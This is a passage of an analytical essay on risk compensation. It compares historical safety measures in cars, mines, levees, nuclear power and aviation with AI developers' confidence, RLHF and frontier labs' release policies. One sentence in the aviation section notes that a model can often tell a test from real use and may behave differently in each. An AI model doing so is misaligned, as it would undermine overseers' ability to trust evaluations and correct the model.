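*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a far larger survey, of 4,260 researchers who answered in June and July 2024. About half of them believed that AGI is inevitable, and this group was much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. They were also more likely to name alignment or existential risk as their greatest worry, though only 5% did so, compared with 1% of those who doubted that AGI is inevitable. With shares that small, the people who wanted speed may not have been the ones who worried. Still,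 researchers can evidently want speed for reasons other than trust in control. Someone who thinks AGI will arrive whatever anyone does may see little point in waiting.

An older survey shows why overall percentages don't answer the question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. Of those asked, 57% rated the alignment problem as harder than other problems in AI. When asked what speed of progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 35% chose slower progress than at the time and 38% chose faster. Unless the two questions went to very different people, at least some researchers thought alignment was harder than other problems but didn't want progress to slow.

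Opinion seems to have moved towards caution since then. In a new survey reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. Roughly two-thirds of alignment researchers seem to support a pause or a slowdown, according to AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*. Most of them also disagree that alignment work should stop if it has some chance of advancing capabilities. Working on control evidently doesn't make most of them favour faster development, although people who worried about AI from the start are more likely to choose that work.

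### Which belief comes first

These surveys cannot show that confidence in control makes people want faster AI development. The influence could run the other way, since people who have staked their careers or large investments on rapid progress have a strong motive to believe that AI can be controlled. General enthusiasm for technology could also easily produce both opinions. Tech Brew (2025), reporting on the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, noted that people who believe AGI is inevitable were also more likely to see more benefits than risks in AI.

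If confidence that AI can be controlled makes people want to move faster, honest testing that lowers their confidence should slow them down. But if people are confident because they already want to move fast, they will find reasons to dismiss the tests.

Randomly changing people's beliefs and then measuring their preferences would show whether the beliefs affect the preferences. Field's survey included a small attempt at the first step. Each respondent received one of four texts at random, three about the dangers of technology and one an ordinary news story about AI. Respondents became slightly more worried on average, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. A few pages of reading apparently can't change experts' confidence enough for researchers to study how it affects their preferences.

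Even a firm preference for slower development may not change how fast anyone works. Respondents to the 2023 survey were told to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally. Their answers therefore reflect the pace they want for the world rather than what they would do in a race, and a researcher could honestly answer "slower" while still trying to beat a rival.

### From volunteers to companies

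Participants in the AI race experiment had at most a £5 bonus at stake and two minutes for each decision. AI companies have billions at stake, can spend months on a release, and employ staff to estimate the risks. They might respond to a change in risk much more than the participants did, which would mean more risk compensation than the experiment found. But a company also has investors, existing contracts and known rivals, any of which could keep it developing at the same pace regardless of its test results.

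Company staff also expect more from AI than the public does. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, found that 91% of Anthropic staff who answered expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. In Trammell's model, how far a developer goes depends on how much it values further capabilities, so staff could react to a safety gain differently from the public. In *Will AI harm humans?*, a CBS News poll from September 2026, ordinary Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, though they don't decide when a company releases a model.

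Academics are a better but imperfect stand-in. More than three-quarters of the respondents in O'Donovan and colleagues' survey worked at universities or research organisations, and two-thirds of Field's respondents were academics. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers and found that academics were more sceptical of explosive AI progress than company researchers were. Twenty of the 25 nevertheless named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. Many of the interviewees worked for companies that are trying to automate AI research.

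## Safety measures and safety claims in cars, mines, flood plains and nuclear power

The volunteers in the AI race experiment risked a few pounds, but drivers, mine owners, builders and power companies have responded to safety measures with lives and fortunes at stake. Much like an AI developer whose system has become safer, or seems to have, they could keep the extra safety or use it to do more. Economists and historians have measured some of the results.

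### Seat belts, airbags and brakes

In the late 1960s the United States began to require safety equipment in new cars, including seat belts, padded instrument panels, dual brakes and steering columns that absorb energy in a crash. Peltzman's 1975 study concluded that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate" (quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation*, 2023). According to Econlib, fewer people died inside cars, but more pedestrians and motorcyclists died. Peltzman argued that drivers drove more aggressively because they felt less likely to die in a crash.

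Nobody could observe how many people would have died without the rules, so Peltzman's assistant had to estimate it from other data, and the whole finding depends on that estimate. Suppose 50,000 people die in a year with the rules in place, and the estimate of deaths without them is also 50,000. The rules then seem to have achieved nothing. But if 60,000 would really have died, the rules saved 10,000 lives, and there may be little offset to explain.

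Other economists soon got different answers. *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (Robertson, 1977) cited research in which seat belts and safer designs had substantially reduced occupant deaths. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some offset from riskier driving, but much less than the equipment's direct benefit. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or no offset. *Buckle up or slow down?* (Chirinko and Harper, 1993) did find an important offset, but could not estimate its size precisely.

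In the interview *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, Peltzman called his 1975 study "a primitive piece of work" and said an undergraduate who handed it in today would have to redo it. He still thinks drivers respond to safer cars, and sees the dispute as being about how much they respond.

National figures also don't separate the equipment's effect from differences in who buys it. If careful drivers buy the safer cars, those cars will crash less even if the equipment is useless. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), in *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, therefore followed 1,307 drivers in Washington State from 1992 to 1996. Careful drivers were more likely to buy airbags and anti-lock brakes, which keep the wheels from locking so that the driver can steer while braking hard. Neither device had a statistically significant effect on collisions or injuries,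 and the researchers concluded that drivers had traded the extra safety for faster trips.

Their data are too limited to support that. The sample contained only 16 accidents with an evident injury or worse, and nobody measured how fast the drivers went. The best estimate was that airbags cut the risk of such an injury by about 20%, roughly what government engineers had predicted for injuries before airbags became common. But the margin of error runs from a cut of nearly 70% to an increase of nearly 30%, so the drivers may have offset all of the benefit or none of it.

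*Improved safety through improved technical measures* describes a Munich trial that avoided the problem of careful buyers by randomly assigning taxi drivers to cars with or without anti-lock brakes. Researchers collected accident data from 1981 to 1983 and studied the drivers' behaviour and attitudes in 1985 and 1986. They identified six ways in which drivers compensated. For example, some paid less attention because they felt safer, and some overestimated how much the brakes would help in certain conditions.

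Taxis with and without anti-lock brakes crashed equally often, so by crash count the brakes' benefit was fully offset. But Evans notes in *Antilock Brake Systems and Risk of Different Types of Crashes in Traffic* that the crashes the brakes apparently caused were milder than the ones they prevented, so the brakes probably reduced total harm. In Canadian insurance data, by contrast, cars with anti-lock brakes had 9% fewer claims, but the average claim was 10% larger, so the total amount claimed was almost unchanged (0.91 × 1.10 = 1.00).

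Some of the missing benefit of anti-lock brakes has causes other than reckless driving. Evans, who worked for General Motors, compared seven of the company's models from the year before anti-lock brakes became standard with the same models a year later. On wet roads, the newer cars were 32% less likely to run into the car ahead and 30% more likely to be hit from behind. A car that stops faster gives the driver behind less time to react. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, noted that cars with anti-lock brakes also seemed to have more crashes involving no other vehicle, enough to cancel almost all the benefit. This could be because people drove faster, or because anti-lock brakes let them steer while braking hard and they swerved off the road in emergencies.

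*An investigation of behavioural adaptation to airbags and antilock brakes* provides some direct evidence that safety equipment changes how people drive. Taxi drivers with anti-lock brakes kept a shorter gap to the car ahead. They didn't drive faster, though dense traffic may have prevented them from doing so. The results suggest that drivers compensate more for equipment that prevents accidents than for equipment that only reduces injuries. This may be because drivers feel better brakes at every hard stop but get no feedback from an airbag until it deploys.

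### Racing drivers

Motor racing lacks many of the complications of ordinary traffic. In NASCAR, the American stock-car series, the cars are similar, and the organisers decide what safety equipment everyone uses and record every race. Russell Sobel, quoted in Insurance Journal's *Auto Safety Backfires at NASCAR, Says Professor* (2007), said researchers could observe how the same drivers behaved on the same tracks as their cars became safer.

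Sobel and Nesbit (2007), in *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly*, tested whether NASCAR drivers drove more recklessly as their cars became safer between 1972 and 1993. According to Building Speed's *NASCAR Drivers' Risky Behavior and the Peltzman Effect* (2015), reckless driving rose by about 2% when cars became 10% safer, which wasn't enough to increase injuries. The economics blog Sex, Drugs and Economics (2014) reports a higher figure, up to 3.8%, from Andrew Maness's study of 662 races between 1994 and 2013.

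To turn these figures into a share of the safety gain, suppose "10% safer" means that a crash is 10% less likely to injure the driver, and that crashes rise in proportion to recklessness. If recklessness rises by 2%, injuries fall to 0.90 × 1.02 = 0.918 of their old level, so drivers give back about 18% of the gain. If it rises by 3.8%, they give back about a third. These studies clearly show that risk compensation exists in racing, which people often cite as the place where it is strongest, but by their estimates drivers give back much less than the full safety gain.

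Two other racing studies found more. *Rubbin' Is Racin'* (Pope and Tollison, 2010) found that after NASCAR required drivers to wear a head-and-neck restraint, serious injuries to drivers almost disappeared, but accidents per race increased, as did the risk to spectators and pit crews, whom the restraint did not protect. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* (Potter, 2011) estimated that Formula One's safety changes of 1963 to 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average, which would mean full compensation. Potter also found that drivers responded more strongly when a crash became less likely to kill them, which is hard to reconcile with the taxi drivers who reacted to brakes and apparently not to airbags. Professionals who know the statistics may react to equipment that ordinary drivers forget about.

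It is unclear whether racing drivers respond more or less strongly to safety measures than people in other activities. They have a lot to gain from passing one more car, which should strengthen their response. But they already drive nearly as fast as the car allows, so they have less restraint to give up than a developer that is deliberately holding back a powerful system.

### The miner's lamp

Coal seams give off methane, which miners called firedamp, and an open flame can make it explode. In 1815 the chemist Humphry Davy found that a flame will not normally pass through fine wire gauze, so he enclosed a miner's lamp in it. The lamp cost five or six shillings. It replaced the steel mill, a hand-driven device that gave a faint light from sparks and could still set off an explosion.

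The mining engineer John Buddle told the House of Lords in 1829 that the lamp had reduced explosions of the kind it was meant to prevent. But he had averaged deaths over 34 years, with the lamp in use for nearly half of them, and found the loss of life "nearly about the same". In *Evidence of J. Buddle before the Select Committee*, he attributed this to owners now working mines "which we could not have possibly worked without it". They had also reopened old collieries for their excellent coal. This fits Trammell's model almost exactly, because owners had avoided dangerous seams until the lamp made them less dangerous to work.

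Buddle managed collieries and had reason to defend both the lamp and the owners, so the claim needs checking against figures. A parliamentary committee reported in 1835 that mine accidents in Northumberland and Durham had killed 447 people in the 18 years before the lamp and 538 in the 18 years after, a rise of 20%. Michael Flinn's history of the British coal industry puts the region's output at about 4.5 million tons in 1800, 5.4 million in 1815 and 6.9 million in 1830. These figures imply that output grew by roughly 30% between the midpoints of the two periods, so deaths per ton fell by about 8%.

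Growing output is therefore enough to explain the extra deaths, but not why such a promising lamp reduced deaths per ton so little. Buddle's explanation was that miners were working more dangerous seams. But mines were already getting more dangerous before the lamp existed. The Pitt Rivers Museum notes that steam engines had let owners dig deeper, where there was more gas, and counts 558 deaths in major incidents in the two counties between 1786 and 1815. James (2015), in *Safety Underground*, describes an exponential rise in deaths from explosions at the start of the nineteenth century. If deaths would have kept climbing at that rate without the lamp, it saved a great many people. The old records are too poor to show whether they would have, and Peltzman had the same problem with cars.

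Mine owners also trusted the lamp too much. Davy had shown by experiment that a draught can push the flame through the gauze. Yet one witness with long experience of mines told a parliamentary committee that he had never heard of this danger until Buddle mentioned it in the same room. After an explosion at the St Hilda pit in 1839, a committee in South Shields spent three years investigating. According to The Spectator's *Report of the South Shields Committee on Accidents in Coal-Mines* (1843), it concluded that owners had relied on lamps "beyond all reasonable bounds" while neglecting ventilation, which mattered far more. One colliery ventilated at least 70 miles of passages through a single pit less than 14 feet across, to save the cost of more shafts.

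So the lamp put mine owners in two of the situations that AI developers can face. It did improve safety in still air, and owners used that gain to mine more dangerous coal, but they overestimated its protection where the air moved. Scientific American's *English Mine Explosions*, from the 1850s, asserts that explosions had "greatly increased" since the lamp, and describes miners who treated it as a kind of charm. This is decent evidence of overconfidence but, without a death rate, poor evidence of increased danger.

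Mine owners also adopted safety measures selectively. A parliamentary committee recommended a safer lamp in 1835, but five years later no mine in the north of England used it, because it kept going out and slowed the work. The Davy lamp spread quickly at least partly because it let owners sell more coal.

In the longer run, mining became much safer. Murray and Silvestre, in *Small-scale technologies and European coal mine safety, 1850–1900*, found that the yearly risk of a fatal accident fell by 50–75% in most of Europe's large coal-producing countries, while Europe's coal output grew sevenfold. Prussia was the exception, but even there the risk fell from the 1880s. In France, coal production nearly doubled between 1885 and 1903, while the number of deaths barely changed and deaths from firedamp explosions fell by three quarters. Their statistical tests link the fall in explosion deaths to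 ventilation fans, as the South Shields committee would have predicted, but they could not run the same test for lamps.

Two eminent French scientists, Mallard and Le Chatelier, wrongly claimed that coal dust could not explode unless firedamp was present. Because of their reputation, the claim misled French researchers for decades. In 1906 an explosion at Courrières killed 1,099 miners.

### Building behind levees

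A levee is an embankment that keeps a river off the surrounding land. It stops frequent, moderate floods but not the rarest and largest. The geographer Gilbert White argued in 1945 that flood losses occur largely because people choose to build where rivers overflow. In 1958 White and colleagues reported that building on American flood plains had continued to grow during two decades of heavy federal spending on flood control. In what researchers now call the levee effect, people stop seeing small floods, conclude that the land is safe, and build more on it, so a flood that gets over the levee does more damage.

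*A Flood of Construction* (Georgic and Klaiber, 2022) estimates that new levees raised the rate of house building by more than 50% compared with areas that had no levee. The effect weakened over time but lasted for decades.

If a levee speeds up building by 50%, the extra houses can eventually cancel its benefit, but this takes a long time. In a hypothetical town, a flood every five years does $10,000 of damage to each house, an average of $2,000 a year. A levee stops these floods but fails once in a hundred years, doing $100,000 of damage to each house, an average of $1,000 a year. Because the levee halves the average loss per house, total losses stay lower until the town has twice as many houses as it would have had without it. This takes 140 years if the levee raises annual growth in the number of houses from 1% to 1.5%, and 30 years if it raises growth from 5% to 7.5%. The levee effect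 is therefore most dangerous where strong demand for houses is already making a town grow fast.

More houses on a flood plain don't necessarily mean more risk. *Quantifying the interplay between levee construction and urban expansion within the floodplains*, a study of levees across the United States, measured how far towns had spread, and it acknowledges that a better definition of the levee effect would include the risk itself.

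*Flood risk can be higher with levees than without them* (2016), by Nicholas Pinter and colleagues, modelled floods on part of the Mississippi with and without levees. It used four sizes of flood, from one that comes every two years on average to one that comes every 400. The levees raised the risk of flood damage for a third of the homes behind them, according to UC Davis' *Behind the Levee*, because the damage is so much worse when a levee fails. Yet in total they prevented $51 million of damage a year. Both results compare flooding with and without levees, so they don't measure whether the levees attracted building. They show that a safeguard can be well worth having on average while making many of the people it protects worse off.

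Safety measures can also change the official view of risk. Federal flood maps exclude land behind levees that meet the government's standard from the danger zones where lenders must require flood insurance. Someone who buys a house behind such a levee receives no warning and may have no flood insurance. A once-in-a-century flood has a 26% chance of occurring during a 30-year mortgage, so most buyers will never find out that they misjudged the risk.

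Route Fifty's *The US is finally curbing floodplain development, new research shows* (2024) reports that less American housing has been built in flood plains since 2000 than the appeal of living near water would lead one to expect. Although developers still built hundreds of thousands of homes there, the levee effect is evidently one influence among several, and local rules that keep builders off risky land can outweigh it.

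### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami about 14 metres high struck the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. Its owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had prepared the plant for waves of less than 6 metres. The water knocked out the emergency power supply, three reactors melted down, and about 150,000 people had to leave their homes.

In 2008, three years before the Fukushima Daiichi accident, TEPCO's own staff calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the plant. Managers treated the figure as hypothetical, asked outside engineers for further study and built no new defences. Japan's power lines were very reliable, and regulators treated this as a reason to leave out a safeguard. Since 1990 their guidelines had told operators that they need not plan for a long loss of all power, because somebody would soon restore the supply.

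The International Atomic Energy Agency (2015) concluded that a major factor in the Fukushima Daiichi accident was the assumption that Japanese nuclear plants were "so safe that an accident of this magnitude was simply unthinkable". The commission appointed by Japan's parliament (2012) called the accident man-made and put more weight on collusion between the plant's operator, TEPCO, the regulators and the government. TEPCO's own reform plan of the same year describes a less innocent motive than complacency. Managers had feared that new protection against severe accidents would suggest the existing plants weren't safe, which could alarm local people, invite lawsuits and force the company to shut reactors down. Public assurances that a product is safe may therefore discourage a company from making it safer.

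Belief in safety reduced the effort that went into preparation, but none of this is evidence that it sped up development. Japan brought only five new reactors into operation in the ten years before the accident. In the terms of Trammell's model, the operator left C unchanged and let S fall short. An AI company could do the same by cutting back its monitoring after a few years without incidents, and the problem would not show up in its release dates.

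The importance of the belief is still disputed. Japanese courts have disagreed over whether TEPCO's executives should have foreseen the tsunami. The Onagawa plant, which was closer to the earthquake and belonged to another company, stood on higher ground and shut down safely. Its owner worked under the same regulators and amid the same national belief, so the belief can't fully explain the accident at TEPCO's plant.

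### Why flying kept getting safer

Commercial aviation superficially resembles a case of risk compensation, because safer aircraft persuaded people to fly. The International Civil Aviation Organization counted about 310 million airline passengers in 1970 and about 4.5 billion in 2019. If the risk per passenger had stayed the same, deaths would have risen more than fourteenfold.

Airline deaths fell instead. Barnett and Reig Torra (2024), in *Airline safety: Still getting better?*, put the risk of death per boarding at one in 350,000 for 1968 to 1977 and one in 13.7 million for 2018 to 2022. Multiplying these risks by the passenger numbers above gives almost 900 deaths a year at the earlier rate and traffic, and about 330 at the later ones.

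Airlines also took some of the safety gain as performance. For decades, American rules kept twin-engined airliners within an hour's flight of an airport, in case an engine failed. As engines improved, the regulator extended this to two hours in 1985 and three in 1988, and twin-engined aircraft took over the Atlantic routes. But an airline could use the longer limits only after its type of engine had proved reliable enough in service. The three-hour limit required no more than about one engine shutdown per 50,000 hours of running.

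Several things made this possible. A crash kills the crew along with the passengers and is widely reported. Independent investigators publish the cause, and every airline with the same aircraft can fix the fault. Pilots have been able to report near misses in confidence since the 1970s, so the industry also learns from failures that hurt nobody. The main recent exception to the trend is the Boeing 737 MAX. Two crashes of the new aircraft killed 346 people, and authorities around the world grounded it within days of the second. Boeing had developed it in a race to catch up with a rival Airbus model, and the regulator had left much of the safety checking to Boeing.

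### What predicts the response, and how much of it AI shares

These cases are few, and they are famous partly because something went wrong, so any pattern in them is closer to a hypothesis than a finding. Still, a large reward for taking more risk seems to matter. Mine owners gained whole seams of coal and racing drivers gain places, whereas a commuter who brakes later gains a few seconds. AI developers' rewards are closer to the mine owners', since a more capable model can win a market. Anthropic released Fable 5 only two months after holding back that class of model.

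The reward alone can't be enough, though, because airlines had an enormous one. Who suffers the harm seems to matter more. The mine owners who sent men into gassy seams mostly didn't go down themselves, and pit crews had no say in how NASCAR protected its drivers. Racing drivers take more risks when they are better protected, even though their own lives are at stake, so risk compensation doesn't require the harm to fall on others. But when it does, risk compensation loses its natural limit. AI companies would share the harm from a catastrophe, but most of the loss from anything smaller would fall on other people.

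Rare failures and slow feedback stop people from noticing that they have taken more risk, though neither gives anyone a motive to take it. Fukushima Daiichi ran for 40 years before the tsunami hit, and a house behind a levee can stay dry for even longer.

Ordinary AI failures, such as wrong answers, broken code and jailbreaks, happen every day and come to light quickly, and developers can correct them much as airlines correct theirs. Aviation's record is a fair reason to expect that AI can become safer in this respect while its use grows. Catastrophic AI failures have no such record. A developer that gains confidence from thousands of harmless days is like a homeowner who feels safe behind a levee because it hasn't flooded yet. Those days don't show how severe a failure the developer's safeguards could prevent.

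Even the record of everyday use is weaker evidence of safety for an AI model than for an aircraft. An airliner's design stays in service for decades, so what investigators learn from one crash protects passengers for years, while Anthropic released a successor to Fable 5 within three months. A model can also often tell a test from real use and may behave differently in each, whereas a wing bends the same way whether or not an inspector is on board. The regulator that let twin-engined airliners cross the Atlantic could set a limit of one engine shutdown per 50,000 hours because engines had run for millions of hours and sometimes failed. No AI developer has a comparable figure for loss of control, and if all goes well there will never be enough failures to calculate one.

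## AI developers when confidence rose: human feedback training and release rules

Two developments that outsiders can follow made AI companies more confident in their control of their models. Around 2022, companies learned to train chatbots on human feedback, which made the chatbots more helpful and better at refusing harmful requests. From 2023, they wrote policies that allow stronger models once the company judges its safeguards adequate. Both developments are evidence of how developers act when they trust their control more, but neither has a comparison group, and no AI company can measure loss of control the way airlines measure engine shutdowns.

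### Training on people's preferences

The best-known early example of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is InstructGPT, which OpenAI introduced in early 2022. The researchers started from the base model GPT-3 and took three steps:

1. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to sample requests, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them.
2. The contractors ranked several of the model's answers to the same request from best to worst. The researchers used these rankings to train a separate network, the reward model, to predict which answer a person would prefer.
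3. The language model answered more requests, the reward model scored the answers, and reinforcement learning adjusted the language model so that it scored higher.

The reward model gives each answer a score r, and training fits the scores to the contractors' choices with the formula

P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

If the reward model scores answer A one point above answer B, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. The reward model can score far more answers than the contractors could read, but it only approximates their preferences, and enough training against it will produce strange answers that it scores too highly. The researchers therefore subtracted points when the language model drifted too far from the version that imitated the contractors.

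Contractors preferred the answers of a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, they preferred InstructGPT about 85% of the time. InstructGPT also made up information about half as often as GPT-3 in tasks such as summarising. The reinforcement learning for the largest version used less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3.

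Users therefore benefited more from a cheap alignment technique than from a hundredfold increase in model size. The training made the small model's knowledge much easier to access, though the model still had no more knowledge than the large one. This raised the value of the product more than it raised the model's capabilities in the strict sense.

### ChatGPT and its rivals

OpenAI used nearly the same method for ChatGPT, which it released to the public for free on 30 November 2022. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January, the fastest growth they could recall for a consumer internet app.

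Google already had a conversational model, LaMDA, but had not released it to the public. In December 2022, its managers told staff that wrong answers could hurt Google's reputation more than a start-up's. In early February 2023, Google announced a chatbot based on LaMDA, the same week Microsoft added one to Bing. Anthropic had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research. It began offering Claude to customers in March 2023, explaining that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

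Google and Anthropic both released a kind of model they had been holding back, apparently in response to OpenAI's success rather than because they had better control of their own systems. If so, OpenAI's alignment technique sped up other companies without making them more confident that they could control their models.

### Did alignment research speed up capabilities?

Guest and colleagues distinguish four ways alignment work can speed up capabilities. More useful systems can accelerate progress, alignment findings can carry over to capabilities, developers can divert money meant for alignment, and impressive results can attract more people to the field. ChatGPT fits the last one best.

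*Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (Christiano, 2023) defended research on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) two months after ChatGPT appeared. Christiano had worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. The paper argues that researchers can't make much progress on harder alignment problems until they have put basic solutions into practice. It adds that more ambitious methods, in which AI systems help people judge answers that are too difficult for them to judge alone, use many of the same components.

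Christiano gave several reasons for thinking the effect on speed was small. Training a model to imitate good answers works nearly as well as RLHF, so RLHF didn't matter much for revenue at the time. As RLHF came to matter more, companies would have developed it anyway. Safety researchers are also a small share of the field and aren't trying to speed it up. Christiano's "wild" guess was that his own involvement in RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. Without that work, part of any delay would have been temporary, because people would have underestimated the models for longer and then invested more abruptly once they noticed what the models could do.

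One critic found this hard to believe so soon after ChatGPT. The critic thought RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and estimated that ChatGPT had led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. Christiano replied that the underlying model had also improved a lot since GPT-3, and that ChatGPT succeeded because it was free, easy to use and made for conversation, at a time when most people hadn't noticed how good language models were.

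Christiano and the critic came closer to agreeing once they compared definitions. The critic was counting total AI investment of $200–500 billion a year, so $10 billion was an increase of 2–5%, which Christiano could accept. Christiano thought such an increase might bring artificial general intelligence forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only a year. The critic estimated 8 to 16 weeks, expecting much of the new money to go directly into building more general AI and thinking that Google and Microsoft might start to race. All of these figures are guesses, but even the highest is only about four months. The critic worried more about the number of companies joining the race, and the race models give that worry some support, since total risk in Gan's model rises with every additional lab.

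Another commenter argued that the safety researchers achieved nothing if companies would have developed RLHF anyway, and sped up AI if they wouldn't have. Christiano answered that it matters when a technique is developed, and that any harm from speed has to be weighed against the benefits. This seems right, but it means the defence depends on what safety researchers did with their head start. Christiano conceded that the follow-up methods mostly hadn't worked on models the size of GPT-3. He had expected them to work on models about a hundred times smaller than they turned out to need, so the head start, though real, was less useful than planned.

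The exchange also predates what may be the larger effect. From 2024, companies applied reinforcement learning on a large scale to mathematics and programming, and this did raise capabilities in the strict sense. Experience with RLHF probably helped them build the training systems. But reinforcement learning is much older than RLHF, and nobody has worked out how much of the later progress depended on RLHF.

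### More useful, or more releasable?

RLHF could have sped up AI development just by making models more useful. A product that answers questions well earns money and attracts investors, even if nobody at the company thinks it is safer. RLHF could also have made companies feel safe enough to release models they would otherwise have held back, and only this second effect is risk compensation.

One reader of Christiano's post suggested that, compared with training on good examples, RLHF might improve typical answers only a little but prevent many more bad ones, and that companies may decide what to release largely by how well they can prevent bad answers. If so, comparisons of average quality would miss most of RLHF's influence on releases.

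GPT-4 is the best evidence for an effect on willingness to release. OpenAI finished the model's original training in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, after months of adversarial testing and further training on human feedback. OpenAI never meant to release the unrestrained version that Nathan Labenz tested. The feedback training was probably a condition for release, though it also accounted for part of the delay.

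Other companies released chatbots they controlled badly. Two weeks before ChatGPT, Meta released a demo of Galactica, a model for scientific text, and withdrew it after three days because it wrote confident nonsense. Commenters on Christiano's post suspected that Microsoft had not used RLHF on its Bing chatbot. One called the result "economically unviable". Others blamed careless work, noting that older models trained without RLHF repeated themselves less than Bing did.

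Meta and Microsoft both released poorly controlled models. The poor control then led Meta to withdraw its model within days and Microsoft to shorten conversations. These few cases suggest that RLHF mattered less for whether a company launched a chatbot than for whether it could keep the chatbot available to 100 million people. Keeping it available still affects how widely people use AI, which is part of what C represents in Trammell's model.

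### What would have happened without it

Two OpenAI models from 2022 offer the closest thing to a comparison. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate highly rated answers and text-davinci-003 with a reward model and reinforcement learning. Christiano had seen tests that showed a real but modest difference. One user who had tried to hold conversations with the older model found ChatGPT much better as soon as it came out. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the training method, because the newer models may also have had different training data, and ChatGPT was trained specifically for dialogue.

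Other companies might also have developed RLHF independently. The critic doubted this because, by late 2022, the only other company with a similar system seemed to be Anthropic, whose founders came from OpenAI. The critic overlooked DeepMind, which described Sparrow, a chatbot trained on human feedback, in September 2022. But Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the Sparrow paper, had worked on RLHF with Christiano at OpenAI, so DeepMind's work shows that the idea was spreading, not that anyone had reached it independently.

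Without RLHF, a popular chatbot would probably have arrived somewhat later and made more embarrassing mistakes. A delay of years is hard to believe, because the underlying models were improving quickly and training on good examples already worked fairly well. RLHF clearly increased demand for AI, but the evidence that it did so by making developers feel safe is much weaker.

### Policies that turn confidence into permission

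Confidence has a formal role in the release policies. Until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) committed the company not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. The policy set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, such as giving significant help to people who want to make biological weapons, and required stronger safeguards for any model that reached one. From October 2024, Anthropic also had to make a positive case that a model was far enough below a threshold, because tests fixed in advance might miss new dangers.

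OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is similar. Its April 2025 version has two levels: High, for models that could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and Critical, for models that could open up new ones. It tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. OpenAI may release a model at the High level once its leaders accept that the safeguards reduce the risk enough. The same revision removed persuasion from the tracked risks.

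Under such a rule, leaders can release the same model they had earlier forbidden if they become convinced that a filter works, even if they are mistaken. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post that reads the report from a security angle, notes that Anthropic had disclosed a gap in its classifiers that went unnoticed for eleven months. The company then raised its past estimate of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, though not above "low". During those months, its models were in use under safeguards that it believed were more complete than they were.

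Developers can also change the standard itself. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protecting model weights against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under that standard. Its reason for the change, given in the change log of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), was that theft by the few capable insiders would add little to the dangers the standard was meant to address. That may be true, but outsiders have little reason to trust a company's finding that it meets a standard it has just relaxed.

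### When rivals go ahead

The largest change came on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separated what the company plans to do regardless of other developers from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic no longer promises to follow the industry recommendations if other developers don't. Firstpost reported that the new version removed the requirement to pause training when a model's abilities exceeded what the company's safety controls could handle, and that Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

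In an appendix, Anthropic states what it will do in relation to its rivals. The appendix applies to "highly capable" models, meaning those that could replace the company's entire research staff at a competitive cost or that dramatically accelerate AI progress.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and clearly no rival soon will | Delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
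| All rivals with such models can make strong safety arguments | Match or exceed their precautions, and delay if necessary |
| One rival has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| A close rival has weak safeguards | No specific commitment to delay |

Most of the race models describe the situation in the last row. Anthropic adds that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix doesn't cover, but this leaves the decision to its leaders at the time. Since April 2025, a related clause in OpenAI's framework has allowed the company to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must say publicly that it is doing so, confirm that the danger has changed, and judge that the lower requirements would not meaningfully increase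 the overall risk of severe harm.

Anthropic argues that if one company pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace and the careful company can no longer do safety research at the frontier. It acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen". In Gan's model, a single lab that slowed down still reduced the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 57%. But the model treats all labs as equally careful, so it leaves out the benefit Anthropic claims to bring by staying at the frontier. Anthropic's argument depends on the size of that benefit, and Anthropic, which has to estimate it, also profits from a high estimate.

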